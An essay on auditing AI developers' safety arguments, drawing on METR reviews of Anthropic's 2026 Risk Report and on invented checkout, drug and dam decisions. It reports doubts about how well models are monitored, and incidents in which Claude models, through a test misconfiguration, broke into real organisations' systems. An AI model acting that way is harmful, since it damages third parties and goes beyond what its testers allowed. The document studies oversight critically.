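Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes written arguments that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A reader can audit such an argument much as they would audit a world model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend, on eight main claims. The seventh, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is a claim that nothing important is missing, like the third condition in the guaranteed-safe AI proposal.

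METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the case in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would have had less reason to doubt the monitoring.

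Despite these examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right in its main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on how well the safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

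This case is better evidence for including concrete examples in an audit than for replacing the audit with them. The reviewers found the examples by reading a fuller document, and they needed the written argument to know which claims the examples counted against. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions. Outsiders still can't check the examples.

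METR had reached similar mixed verdicts before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) identified a possibility that Anthropic's evaluations could miss, but agreed that the risk was low, partly because of the models' limited capabilities. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's case and found the written argument inadequate, but accepted its conclusion because of evidence that came only after release. A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities becomes less secure as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still considered the catastrophic risk from July's models low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

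METR had access to far more of Anthropic's private data for the November review, but the extra evidence did not settle everything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

### When effects can expose an omission

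For a decision's effects to show what its model left out, four things have to be true:

- The effect appears soon enough for someone to act on it.
- Someone measures it.
- They can trace it to the decision.
- The harm done in the meantime is tolerable.

Measurement can fail even when a complete record exists. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. According to the test instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anyone could have checked this assumption by trying to load a web page from inside the test.

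Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and announced them on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR. That set included a fourth incident, from January, so the evidence had existed for about seven months before anyone looked at it. Because Anthropic now knew what to look for, it could then scan roughly 481 million transcripts. It had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious.

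Here are three invented decisions, each with an omission.

An AI rewrites an online shop's checkout so that it resends a payment if the bank doesn't reply within five seconds. The rewrite doesn't account for cases where the bank took the money but its reply was lost, so some customers pay twice.

**A medical recommendation.** An AI recommends a blood-pressure drug, using a model that leaves out the drug's slow damage to some patients' kidneys.

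An AI plans a large dam using a model that covers water and electricity but not the silt that the river carries to its delta. Once the dam traps the silt, the delta begins to sink and the sea covers the farmland.

| | Checkout code | Blood-pressure drug | Dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon enough? | Yes, within hours | Only after years | No, it takes decades |
| Does anyone measure it? | Yes, if the shop compares charges with orders | Only if doctors order kidney tests | Only if someone surveys the delta |
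| Traceable? | Yes, by switching the change off | Only by comparing thousands of patients | With difficulty, because the sea is also rising |
| Tolerable? | Yes, the shop can refund people | Not for the patients it injures | No, the land is gone |

The shop can rely mostly on a decision audit. Suppose the new code charges twice for one payment in 500. The shop needs about 1,500 payments to be 95 per cent sure of seeing a double charge, by the 3/n rule used for driverless cars. If it handles 10,000 payments a day and tries the change on 1 per cent of them, the test takes 15 days and the shop has to refund about three payments. Reading the code first is still worthwhile, since a programmer might ask what happens if the payment request runs twice.

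The drug would look like a success at first, because the patient's blood pressure would fall within weeks. Suppose that over five years it raises the share of patients with kidney damage from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. A doctor who gives it to 200 patients should expect three cases instead of two, and nobody would notice the extra one. Researchers would need about 7,700 patients on the drug and as many on another treatment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. By the end of the study, the drug would have damaged the kidneys of about 39 people. Regular blood tests might give an earlier warning, but someone has to suspect kidney damage before ordering them. It makes sense to have a kidney specialist examine the reasoning before the first prescription.

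The dam's effects come too late to help with the decision that caused them. The planners can still learn from other people's decisions by asking what happened downstream of dams that are already 50 years old. They can ask this even if they haven't thought of silt.
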